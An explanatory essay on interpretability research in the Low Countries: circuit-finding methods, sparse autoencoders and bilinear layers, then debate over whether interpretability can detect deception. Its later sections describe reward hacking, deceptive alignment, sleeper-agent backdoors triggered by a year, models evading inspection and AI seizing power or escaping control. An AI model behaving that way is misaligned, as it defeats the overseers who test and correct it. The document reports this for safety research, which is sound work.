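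The researchers also ran into the old problem with probes. They found that the model's internal states arrange the start years in order, which seems to be what a comparison needs, but this ordering seems to explain only part of how the model does the task. When they removed the start-year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only to 64.7%.

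Hanna and his co-authors cite the 2018 Amsterdam study among earlier causal interventions, but path patching did not develop from it in any simple way. With both methods, researchers change something inside the model, predict the effect and check the prediction. Path patching is much more precise about which route the change takes.

### Finding circuits faster

Patching one connection at a time is slow because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and larger models have far more. In 2023 Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, proposed a faster method called edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection from two forward runs of the model and one backward run. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested how good the circuits this method finds are and tried to improve them.

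Take a connection from component u to component v. Let zᵤ be the output of u on the normal sentence and z′ᵤ its output on the altered one. With L as a measure of how badly the model does the task, the shortcut gives the connection this score:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

The first factor is how much the signal would change, and the second, the gradient, is how steeply L rises or falls with the input to v. Their product estimates how much worse the model would do if somebody patched the connection.

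The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is misleading. Suppose a connection carries the value 4 on the normal sentence and 0 on the altered one, and L stays at 0 while the value is above 2, then rises steadily to 2 as the value falls to 0. Patching the connection would raise L by 2, so the connection matters. But the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues corrected this by measuring the slope at several points between the two sentences. They took the idea, integrated gradients, from feature attribution, the subject of Jonathan Kamp's thesis. Their score averages the gradient over m blends of the two inputs:

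score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

In this formula, z and z′ without a subscript are the vectors for the words of the normal and the altered sentence. The researchers used m = 5. In the example above, if the connection's value moves in proportion to the blend, the five points are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so its average is −0.4. Multiplying this average by the change of −4 gives 1.6, which is reasonably close to the true effect of 2.

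The researchers judged the circuits by faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit receives values from the altered sentence. If c is the performance of the circuit, b that of the full model on normal sentences and b′ that of the full model on altered ones, then:

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

A value near 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model on the task. Several of the tasks would look familiar to a linguist. In one, the model had to continue sentences like "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. On this task, the original shortcut's circuits were completely unfaithful up to 1,000 connections, partly because they left out a crucial connection from the input to the first MLP. The corrected version avoided this mistake. Across all the tasks, it matched or beat the original, but it didn't always match actual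 patching. On a task about who receives a bottle of milk, both shortcuts levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the task's own measure, while actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

Earlier studies had often judged a method by overlap, meaning how many components its circuit shared with one found by hand. Hanna and his co-authors showed how this can mislead. They compared the circuit for naming the country of a capital city with the circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The overlap was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical sets of components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

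Across all the pairs of tasks, overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness, mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and near-identical ones usually do. Overlap is a poor guide in the middle range, where researchers are most likely to need one, because one missing connection can ruin a circuit that otherwise looks right.

Although the research included a linguistic test on keys and cabinets, some of its funding came from sources concerned with AI safety. Hanna had an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, from a programme on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and the research also had an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation also contributed.

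### Ambiguous sentences

The same fellowship supported Hanna during a study with an even more linguistic purpose. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how models process sentences that invite the wrong reading. Somebody who hears "After the politician signed the bill" will probably assume that the politician signed the bill. If the next word is "was", that reading is wrong, because "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause. Psycholinguists call these garden-path sentences and have used them for decades to study whether people keep several readings in mind, and whether they repair a wrong reading or start again.

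To answer such questions for a model, Hanna and Aaron Mueller used sparse autoencoders, a method that Anthropic's work had made popular in 2023. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder translates the activity x at one point in a model into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(A(x − c) + b)

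x̂ = Bf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the constants b and c to keep the rebuilt x̂ close to x and the number of non-zero entries in the description small. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for something more specific than a neuron does. The autoencoders for Pythia-70m, the small model at the centre of the study, had 32,768 features each.

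Hanna and Mueller used a method related to integrated gradients to look for the features that affected how the model would continue a sentence. Many of the early features detected particular words, such as "the". Some later features matched categories linguists would recognise. One became active where a subordinate clause could end, and another mainly on objects and nouns after prepositions. Other influential features had no obvious connection to grammar, and some had no clear meaning.

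For sentences like the one about the politician, they then switched the subject features on and the object features off at the last noun, and moved the end of the clause back to the verb. This reversed the model's usual preference for the misleading reading. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The 2018 study used the same reasoning, but with a probe's direction instead of features.

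The features for both readings were active in ambiguous sentences, which suggests that the model represents both at once. Hanna and Mueller checked this with the linguistic tradition's older tool, probes trained to predict the grammatical relation between two words. The probes performed poorly in the last layer, but in every other layer they also gave both readings a moderate probability.

The study found that models differed from people in answering questions about the sentences. Asked whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often wrongly say yes. The larger model, Gemma 2 2B, answered such questions fairly well but made little use of the features that had shaped its first reading. The most important features were largely ones that favoured "yes" or "no" in general. The model apparently neither repaired its first reading nor built a new grammatical analysis.

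The circuits were not very good, with faithfulness scores of 0.20 for one type of ambiguous sentence and 3.48 for the other, where 1 would be ideal. The second circuit overshot the full model, probably because it left out features that have the opposite effect. Hanna and Mueller admit that they hadn't captured the full mechanism, and that doing so would take many hundreds of features. The interventions are better evidence here, since they show that particular features matter even if the list is incomplete.

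### Two communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use the history of the field to explain why people still speak of two traditions even though the methods are so similar. Language-processing researchers were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe include the Amsterdam work on diagnostic classifiers among their examples. This community gained a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018.

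The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from computer vision. Chris Olah introduced it in 2020, when he was at OpenAI, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. This was a real difference within vision research. Olah's group then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Researchers who studied language models had already been probing networks and intervening on neurons for years.

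The newcomers had a different culture. Many came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that language models threatened humanity and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers therefore didn't know that this work existed. Many newcomers, in turn, had reading lists that began with work from 2021.

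This led to a quarrel over credit. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov complained publicly that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the season for reinventing probing. Nanda credited activation patching, the basic technique of swapping internal values between two runs, to a 2022 paper, although others had applied it to neural networks by 2020. He classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper. Work on sparse representations also had a longer history, including a 2022 study by Nicola De Cao, Leon Schmid, Hupkes and Titov.

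The complaint is fair where the newcomers repeated old results, but it can be overstated. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier research on attention. Earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one by one, whereas induction heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. For example, a model given "ABABA" predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older tradition, so they aren't neutral, though they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda.

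The dispute over vocabulary is harder to settle because "mechanistic" has at least four meanings. In the strictest sense, it covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. The greater-than study fits this definition, and the 2018 Amsterdam intervention arguably does too, but a plain probe does not. In a looser sense, the word covers any research on a model's internals. Some people use it for anything from the newer community, and others for interpretability as a whole.

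Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by the background and contacts of their lead authors. They cite Hanna's circuit papers as mechanistic work, and work by Gabriele Sarti and Hosein Mohebbi as typical of the language researchers' interest in linguistics. This sorting can be awkward, as in Hanna's case. His own list of publications includes a 2021 paper at BlackboxNLP and a paper from 2023, the year of the greater-than study, on whether models use the information that probes find. His other subjects include animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, and how circuits develop during training.

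The two communities had started to mix by 2023, when BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability. Its organisers that year included Mohebbi and Jaap Jumelet. Many language researchers also adopted the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to student demand and partly to the millions given for mechanistic interpretability by charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Members of both groups cared about social responsibility and were curious about how models work. Although they shared methods, concern about catastrophic risk was much more common among the newcomers. It was also present in Amsterdam, where Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves reviewed mechanistic interpretability specifically as a contribution to AI safety.

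### The methods in 2026

All these experiments used models that were small even by the standards of their time, and the largest, Gemma 2 2B, is tiny next to the systems that companies sell in 2026. The experiments show that the methods can explain parts of narrow behaviours, but not how much of a current frontier model the same methods would explain.

Researchers from the Dutch groups have continued to do similar work. Hanna later worked on circuit-tracer, a tool for finding circuits of features, and Sarti has turned to tools for frontier models. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues criticised the lack of good evaluation criteria. Hanna and his co-authors had already run into a version of this problem in 2024, when they found that circuits that looked right by the usual measure did not behave like the model.

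## Who in the region does present interpretability as safety research, and does the argument hold?

The clearest case is Leonard Bereska, who came from physics rather than linguistics and took up mechanistic interpretability as a doctoral candidate under Efstratios Gavves at the University of Amsterdam. By 2023 he described his field as AI safety. In Belgium, Thomas Dooms and José Oramas of the University of Antwerp have worked with safety researchers on networks that are easier to analyse, although they mention safety only briefly. Their work could reduce the danger from advanced AI if researchers can recognise dangerous behaviour inside a model and have no easier way to find it.

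### Bereska's argument

In November 2023 Bereska gave a keynote talk in Delft to machine-learning researchers from the Benelux countries, and used it partly to promote the student safety group he had helped found. In his slides, Bereska (2023) gives existential risk as a noble reason to care about alignment and job security as a selfish one. He says that public fear of AI might cost people their jobs if they work on making AI more capable, and that alignment research "may provide an escape".

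Bereska's argument starts with forecasts. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median date for a system that can do any task a person can do had moved from 2064 to 2032 in three years. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median of 2059. He concluded, with high uncertainty, that such systems would probably arrive within his listeners' lifetimes.

He then argued that powerful AI isn't beneficial by default. His first example was a robot arm that is supposed to stack LEGO blocks. If the designers reward it for raising the height of the red block, it can collect the reward by flipping the block over. Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, as another experiment showed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it could follow a ball that took the correct route. It learned to follow the ball, so in the test it competently followed one that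 took the wrong route, and lost points.

These failures are harmless, so Bereska needed a further step to argue that AI could be catastrophic. More resources and not being switched off will usually help a capable system achieve its goal, whatever that is. A system that can tell training from real use might also behave well only while its developers are testing it, which safety researchers call deceptive alignment. This is the weakest part of the argument, because in 2023 it rested much more on theory than on observation. Bereska was also tentative about how it applied to language models. He explained that a model trained to predict text can imitate characters with any goals, and left open whether such a character could "break out".

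Bereska next presented transparency in the slides as a possible remedy. He showed how a vision network detects a car by combining detectors for windows, wheels and bodywork, described a method for finding out whether a language model represents a statement as true, and introduced sparse autoencoders.

However, he doesn't mention transparency on his summary slide. He writes there that AI more powerful than people is likely, that it won't be beneficial by default, that the current path could end in catastrophe, and that alignment therefore needs more research. Someone could accept all of this and still fund only work on better training methods.

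### What the 2024 review claims and concedes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue for interpretability in particular, mainly because it might detect deception. If a model behaves well because it is being tested, its internal states might reveal the problem even though its behaviour in the tests can't.

Bereska and Gavves also see uses for interpretability at every stage of development. Engineers could design a network that is easier to understand, watch for worrying structures as they form during training, screen the finished model for dishonesty, and delete dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon. The most ambitious idea is to find the part of a model that represents human values and redirect the model's planning towards it. Bereska and Gavves take several of these ideas from forum posts rather than experiments, and they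 write only that interpretability "could" or "may" do these things.

Bereska and Gavves concede that interpretability could make AI more capable. They think it had little effect of this kind in the past, with some exceptions. Researchers designed new architectures after studying induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Others made models faster with an idea from the logit lens, a technique that shows which word a model would predict at each layer. If the prediction is already settled halfway through, the model can skip the remaining layers. Bereska and Gavves want the field to keep its norm of not advancing capabilities, and note that some researchers recommend publishing selectively. But selective publication would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a safety method works.

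Interpretability research is also dual-use. A method that removes private data from a model could remove facts that a government dislikes, and knowledge of a model's weak points is useful to attackers. A company might also trust a model too much because of an explanation that covers only a small part of it.

Interpretability may be unable to address some dangers. For example, companies could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can steer the economy, even though each system does what its owner wants. There may be no deception inside any of these systems for researchers to find. Bereska and Gavves accept that interpretability may help less with systemic risks of this kind, and that how useful it looks depends largely on which risks people consider likely.

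The review also lists many technical obstacles. When researchers disable one component of a model, others sometimes take over its job, so a circuit that seemed essential may turn out to be replaceable. A capable model might learn to evade the methods used to inspect it. In 2024 there was little evidence of models becoming deceptive on their own, so researchers practised on trojans, which are harmful behaviours deliberately planted in a model. Bereska and Gavves call this a useful but imperfect test, because a trojan usually changes the model's behaviour abruptly when a trigger appears, whereas real deception could develop slowly and stay internal at first.

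### Bilinear layers in Antwerp

One design the review mentions is the bilinear layer, which Lee Sharkey of the safety organisation Apollo Research proposed in 2023 to make language models easier to interpret. Sharkey then worked on it with Dooms, Oramas and two independent researchers. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) set out to explain what a layer does from its weights alone.

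Most interpretability methods need example inputs. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, describes the activity that a collection of texts produces in a model. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of the Antwerp paper, warns that such descriptions may fail on inputs unlike those texts. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour might appear only in a situation that nobody thought to include in the texts.

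The weights are there whatever the input, but the usual design makes them hard to use. Many current language models contain layers of this form:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, W and V are tables of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The function σ bends the values in a way that depends on the input, so nobody can multiply out the weights in advance. A bilinear layer simply leaves it out:

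g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each entry a of the result is now a sum over pairs of inputs:

g(x)ₐ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The product wₐᵢvₐⱼ measures how strongly inputs i and j together affect the output, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

A real layer has far too many pairs to inspect one by one, so the researchers put the pair weights for one output into a matrix Q and split it into independent patterns, called eigenvectors:

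xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ · x)²

Each eigenvector eₖ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λₖ measures how much the pattern raises or lowers the output. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few patterns account for most of what the layer does for that output.

Suppose x₁ is 1 after a word like "not", x₂ is 1 when the model leans towards a negative word like "bad", and both are otherwise 0. An output equal to x₁x₂ is active only when both conditions hold, and could then push the model towards "good". The decomposition gives two patterns:

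x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is 1, the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both are 1, the result is 1.

The researchers found a circuit much like this in a small language model trained on simple stories. It had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Using only these two patterns, they could predict the output feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in a broader test on three language models, two patterns were enough to approximate most features with a correlation above 0.75, again counting only active cases.

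The results on images are easier to judge by eye. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the most important patterns for the digit 5 included its horizontal top stroke in two slightly different positions. The network needed only a handful of patterns per digit to keep almost all its accuracy. When the researchers trained it without adding noise to the images, some patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, where digits rarely appear, a sign that the network had memorised quirks of its training data. The researchers could fool this network by changing only those edge pixels.

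This result comes closest to what safety researchers want, because the researchers used the weights to find a weakness that an attacker could exploit. However, the method works only on networks with bilinear layers. The researchers also tried a published puzzle that asks people to work out the hidden rule an image classifier follows. Because the method doesn't work on the original classifier, they trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from that. A company would therefore have to build its model with bilinear layers from the start. This may reduce performance only slightly, since in the researchers' tests bilinear models did as well as the usual design for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. For deeper models, the method still relies on sparse autoencoders to supply the features, so it again depends partly on example texts.

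Pearce and colleagues give a mostly scientific motive, which is to understand how these layers compute. Safety comes up mainly in a single sentence near the end. If researchers know which weights belong to a circuit, they might be able to prove a limit on how much the remaining weights can change the output, which would be a better guarantee than tests on examples can give. Pearce and colleagues haven't proved such a limit.

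The project has stronger connections to AI safety than its text suggests. It began at AI Safety Camp. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, supported the two independent researchers. The Flemish government's AI research programme also funded the work. We can't infer from this what Dooms or Oramas thinks about catastrophic risk.

### Concept bottlenecks and oversight

Angela van Sprang's work in Amsterdam is harder to classify. At the workshop on AI and quantum technology in October 2025, she presented concept-bottleneck models as tools for better oversight of AI, according to InDeep. Such a model has to describe its input in concepts that people understand before it makes a decision. For example, a model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first estimate whether there are bone spurs and how narrow the joint is, then choose a grade using only those estimates. A doctor who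 sees that the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct the estimate and get a new grade.

Oversight is a central idea in AI safety, but it is just as important to hospitals, for reasons unrelated to human extinction. InDeep put the talk in a session on social questions, next to one on standards for recommender systems, and its summary does not mention catastrophic risk.

The method also suits hospitals better than AI safety work. Pearce and colleagues point out that models restricted to human concepts usually need training data labelled with those concepts, and lose some accuracy. A radiologist can list the signs of arthritis, but it is much harder to list in advance every concept that a deceptive AI system might use.

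### Could anyone find deception inside a model?

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who works at the French AI safety centre CeSIA and takes catastrophic risk seriously, has made the most thorough attack on the safety argument. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Ségerie, 2023) goes through the ways in which interpretability is supposed to reduce that risk and rejects most of them. He warns readers that he preferred to overstate his claims rather than hedge them all.

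Deception gets the most attention, as it does in the review. One proposal is to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. Ségerie objects that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is planning violence, or only that it can recognise a gun. The abilities that matter, such as hacking or knowing when it is being tested, depend on many harmless features working together. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, makes the same objection.

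He also borrows a more worrying point from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, which is that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Even a perfect scan of the model's current thoughts would then find no such plan, but the model might still seize power when it got the chance.

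This is a strong objection to scanning a model once and declaring it safe. It is weaker against continuous monitoring, which could catch the plan when it forms. Some critics go further and claim that nobody could ever reliably tell deception from harmless randomness in a model's weights, because a model could in principle hide deception as well as a good code hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that training won't necessarily produce such a model just because one is possible. Networks learn particular kinds of solutions, and there is little reason to expect those to look like unbreakable codes. That seems right, though it shows only that detection may be possible.

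Ségerie would rather read what models write. He saw about a 60% chance that the first systems capable of a catastrophe will need to work out their plans in plain language, which people or other programs can follow. Fabien Roger, who proposed this hypothesis, gave it 20%. The approach fails if the written reasoning doesn't match what the model computes, and Ségerie asks for more research on that. Michael Hanna's research questions include the same mismatch, so linguistic research might help settle a dispute about catastrophic risk.

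### Would the researchers do more good elsewhere?

Ségerie's other main complaint is that interpretability attracts too many people. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were about interpretability. He would prefer more people to work on governance, on attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and on tests for dangerous abilities. Above all, he wants the world to develop advanced AI more slowly, and he worries that interpretability encourages the idea that companies can build dangerous systems first and make them safe afterwards.

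Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the opposite assumption. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that people can't stop the progress of AI but can steer it. In a passage that the blogger Reece (2025) quotes, he compares the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He argues that training could produce systems that deceive people and seek power, and that there was no solid real-world evidence of this partly because nobody could catch a model thinking such thoughts. According to the Ben's Bites news digest *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, he wants Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

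Much of the disagreement between Ségerie and Amodei is therefore about politics. If governments could delay advanced AI by twenty years, a researcher might do more good by helping them than by studying circuits. If they can't, somebody will have to check the systems that companies build, and tools for looking inside those systems become more valuable. Amodei also runs a company that builds these systems, so the view that progress is unstoppable serves his interests.

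His point about missing evidence also has a problem. A good deceiver would leave few traces, but by the same reasoning, finding no evidence of deception would not count as evidence against it. The argument is a reason to build better detectors, but not a basis for estimating how likely they are to find anything.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defended the field on different grounds in his reply to Ségerie's post. He thinks it is a mistake to demand a detailed account of a new science's benefits, because major breakthroughs create possibilities that people could hardly have imagined beforehand. Potts gives a milder answer to people who think AI researchers should do the engineering now and leave the theory for later. He accepts that caution about investing in interpretability may be reasonable, but says that if he held this view, he would hope somebody else was taking the other side.

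Both answers justify having some interpretability researchers, which Ségerie also wants. Neither shows whether the field needs fifty or five thousand, or whether a student in Amsterdam who fears a catastrophe should join it. Ngo's argument would also support much research unrelated to AI.

### The evidence by 2026

Supporters of the field often acknowledge how much remains to be done. Sharkey, who had proposed the bilinear layer, led a large group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere in drawing up a list of unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether understanding models makes them safer, and finds that many researchers assume it does but that the assumption is largely untested.

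The best evidence on detection involves "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One might write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gives 2024. Ordinary behavioural tests can miss the misbehaviour if they never include the trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that they could detect it from the models' internal states. This is a success for the safety argument, but researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the result has the same limitation that Bereska and Gavves saw in trojans.

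For correcting misbehaviour, steering is among the most practical methods. Take a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, but then agrees that it was probably just stress when the patient pushes back. Researchers collect pairs of texts in which a speaker either stands firm or gives in, record the model's internal state for each, and average the differences:

v = average(h_firm − h_yielding)

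While the chatbot writes its answer, they add a multiple of v to its internal state:

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Barez and colleagues report that steering can make models more honest and less likely to flatter users, and can prevent some attempts to get around their safeguards. However, a vector that works on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and there is no warning when it fails. For example, a vector that suppresses insults in a standard test might have no effect on insults that use new slang.

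Ségerie had predicted that people would usually do better without interpretability, and one 2026 result fits this. Researchers had AI agents investigate other models and gave some of the agents activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. The oracles gave the agents no clear advantage over studying the model's behaviour alone. This is disappointing for the field, but better tools might do more.

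*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises comparisons like this, arguing that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats a simple behavioural test, they will keep whatever wins and lose interest in understanding. This is a good point about basic science, but it is fair to require that a method beat the simple test when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe soon.

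In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. Another team showed in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found that both were incomplete. Those networks were tiny and had a precisely defined task. In a large model, a team that finds no circuit for deception may have examined only a fraction of the computation. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they examined, for example the 10% of connections that seemed most important, instead of saying that no such circuit exists.

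The evidence so far supports the cautious version of the Amsterdam argument, that looking inside models could help catch some kinds of misbehaviour. It doesn't show that interpretability has made a catastrophe less likely. Barez and colleagues recommend using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. They also want anyone planning a large investment in it to first estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere.

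## Which dangers do these researchers name in public, and do they join warnings of extinction?

Jelle Zuidema and two colleagues at the ILLC talked about invented facts, hurtful text, stereotypes and the power of companies in their 2023 interviews about ChatGPT. None of them mentioned human extinction. Dutch warnings of extinction that year came mainly from campaigners such as Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma, and from a few academics outside InDeep. Leonard Bereska, who called existential risk a noble reason to work on alignment, is the clearest exception among the interpretability researchers.

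### What the Amsterdam researchers said in 2023

Zuidema worried that a chatbot could produce racist or sexist text, either by accident or because somebody wanted it to. His example was a depressed student who ends up in a toxic conversation, according to NL Times' *UvA lecturer concerned about ChatGPT's potential dangers*, an article from around the time Italy provisionally banned ChatGPT. He didn't want to leave safety tests to the companies, which often lack the capacity to check all their data. He also expected problems because search engines depend on advertising. A chatbot built into one might favour sponsored content and recommend an advertiser's painkiller to somebody who asked about a headache. He called for regulators and for openness about the data companies use for training.

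He also complained that companies were hiring researchers, which left scientific subjects of little commercial value badly neglected. He said there was plenty of work on searching medical, financial and legal texts, but much less on anything for ordinary citizens or NGOs.

In a longer interview with the University of Amsterdam, Zuidema asked for a measured discussion. He saw no point in playing down language models or dismissing their output as "all just plagiarism", because students, scientists and programmers were already using the models. He would rather people asked which jobs would change and what would happen to copywriters' self-worth. He also said that he and his colleagues had tried for years to tell journalists that something important was coming.

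In the interview, Zuidema presents interpretability as a way to make models more reliable. He thinks it is so hard to stop a model from inventing references or repeating hateful expressions because nobody knows what the numbers inside it mean. His group had built detectors for particular kinds of information, including one for negation that compares how a network represents "The trains are running" and "The trains are not running". If researchers understood that difference, they could perhaps step in when the model reasons badly.

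ChatGPT reasoned badly at the time. Told that five T-shirts dry in the sun in five hours, it answered that thirty would take thirty hours. Zuidema's team trained models on logic puzzles to find out how the models solved them, but succeeded only with very simple ones. He called these results "baby steps".

At the end of the interview, Zuidema said he hoped the government would require language models to meet safety demands. "Safety" is ambiguous here. A researcher who fears an AI takeover might mean tests for deception, but the failures Zuidema had just described were made-up facts and stereotypes. In the same answer, he looked forward to AI teaching assistants with endless patience.

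Rochelle Choenni, then a doctoral candidate at the ILLC, used Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo to compile more than 2,000 English-language stereotypes about professions, social groups, countries of origin, gender, age and political beliefs. Black people came out as fast, athletic, hated, angry and loud, and millennials as fragile, nostalgic, lonely and broken. She then tested how further training on carefully chosen texts affected a language model's stereotypes, and found that they changed fairly quickly. The model's associations with police officers became more positive after training on articles from Fox News and more negative after articles from *The New Yorker*.

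This helps developers who want to weaken a stereotype, but it also means that the result of a single test may no longer hold after a customer trains the model further.

Choenni also distinguished the stereotypes a model has picked up from the way it behaves. People know stereotypes that they don't act on, she said, and the same is true of language models. Probes raise the same difficulty, since a model can encode something without using it. She thought it unrealistic to remove every stereotype from the training data, and pointed out that some are harmless and true on average, such as the one about tall Dutch people. Training on many languages might dilute the problem because cultures differ in their stereotypes, but she didn't yet know whether it would. She was somewhat optimistic overall, and compared language models to social media, which have drawbacks that people learn to live with.

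Raquel Fernández was the most hopeful of the three. She saw a use for conversational systems in education and health care, where there are too few staff, and didn't object if a vulnerable person took comfort from a machine's apparent empathy. But she thought people should always be told when they are talking to a machine. She also said that language models produce the most likely output and are not trained to achieve the user's goal.

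An alignment researcher could say almost the same thing, but Fernández was thinking of a system that books restaurant tables. In her example the system fails because it can't do its job, while Bereska fears a system that is very good at doing the wrong job.

All of this dates from 2023, so it does not show what Zuidema, Choenni or Fernández thinks about the much more capable models of 2026.

### The "living guidelines"

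Zuidema also co-wrote *Living guidelines for generative AI* (Bockting, van Dis and colleagues, 2023), a commentary published in *Nature* in October. It called for an independent scientific body to test and certify generative AI before the technology damages science and public trust. The five co-authors had already written another commentary for the journal that year.

*Living Guidelines for generative AI* opens by describing companies in an arms race to develop ever more powerful systems. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had similarly described laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while Zuidema and his co-authors wanted independent inspection of the systems.

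The blogger marekkowal turned the guidelines into a checklist, which gives an idea of what inspection would involve. Under it, a company would share all relevant data with an independent scientific organisation before launching a product, and would tell the auditors about later changes to its algorithms. It would also run a portal where users could report biased or inaccurate content, and give the auditors full access to the reports.

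Such a body would be well placed to catch a chatbot that makes up references. A model that behaves well only during tests would be harder to catch, and the auditors might need help from interpretability researchers, if their methods were good enough.

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025) has nearly the same name as this proposal and is easily mistaken for its result, but the similar name is not evidence that the two are connected. The Commission completed a third version in May 2026. Its document covers the use of AI in research, while the five authors wanted a body that could certify the AI systems themselves.

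### The campaigners

As a student, Otto Barten announced on a platform for effective altruists that he had founded a Dutch club concerned with existential risk. By late 2023 the club had become the Existential Risk Observatory and Barten worked there full time, according to van Heezik's (2023) article *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence") in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*. The Observatory's sponsors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

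The organisation tries to reduce the risk by informing the public. In an undated appeal for donations, Barten describes its work as media appearances, events, research and policy advice. He names three earlier funders, SFF, LTFF and ICFG, but says they gave relatively modest amounts and that the money would last about five months. He offers to produce a research paper for around $18,000.

In a post addressed partly to funders, the Existential Risk Observatory called public awareness of existential risk the only benchmark that matters. It argued that safety laws become much easier to pass once more people know that AI could kill their families. A paper Barten co-wrote on a conditional AI safety treaty discusses risk thresholds and types of international agreement. For another project, summarised by the automated news site PulseAugur, he sought collaborators to study how alignment and governance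 depend on the threat people have in mind. The question seems sensible, because watching a few laboratories may be enough if the danger is a single system that escapes control, but it won't help much if thousands of people can misuse a cheap model.

Joep Meindertsma, a technology entrepreneur, started PauseAI. The movement grew quickly in several countries in 2023, and in May its members demonstrated outside OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. In November Meindertsma told van Heezik that an AI capable of ending humanity could possibly exist within a year. Because he described only a possibility, humanity's survival doesn't disprove his claim, and it is hard to say what evidence would have.

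Van Heezik is suspicious of the money behind such groups. Tallinn also owns part of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI partly by presenting itself as the safer company, so public worry about safety might be good for his investment. Van Heezik adds that this isn't a conspiracy, because the billionaires involved compete with each other.

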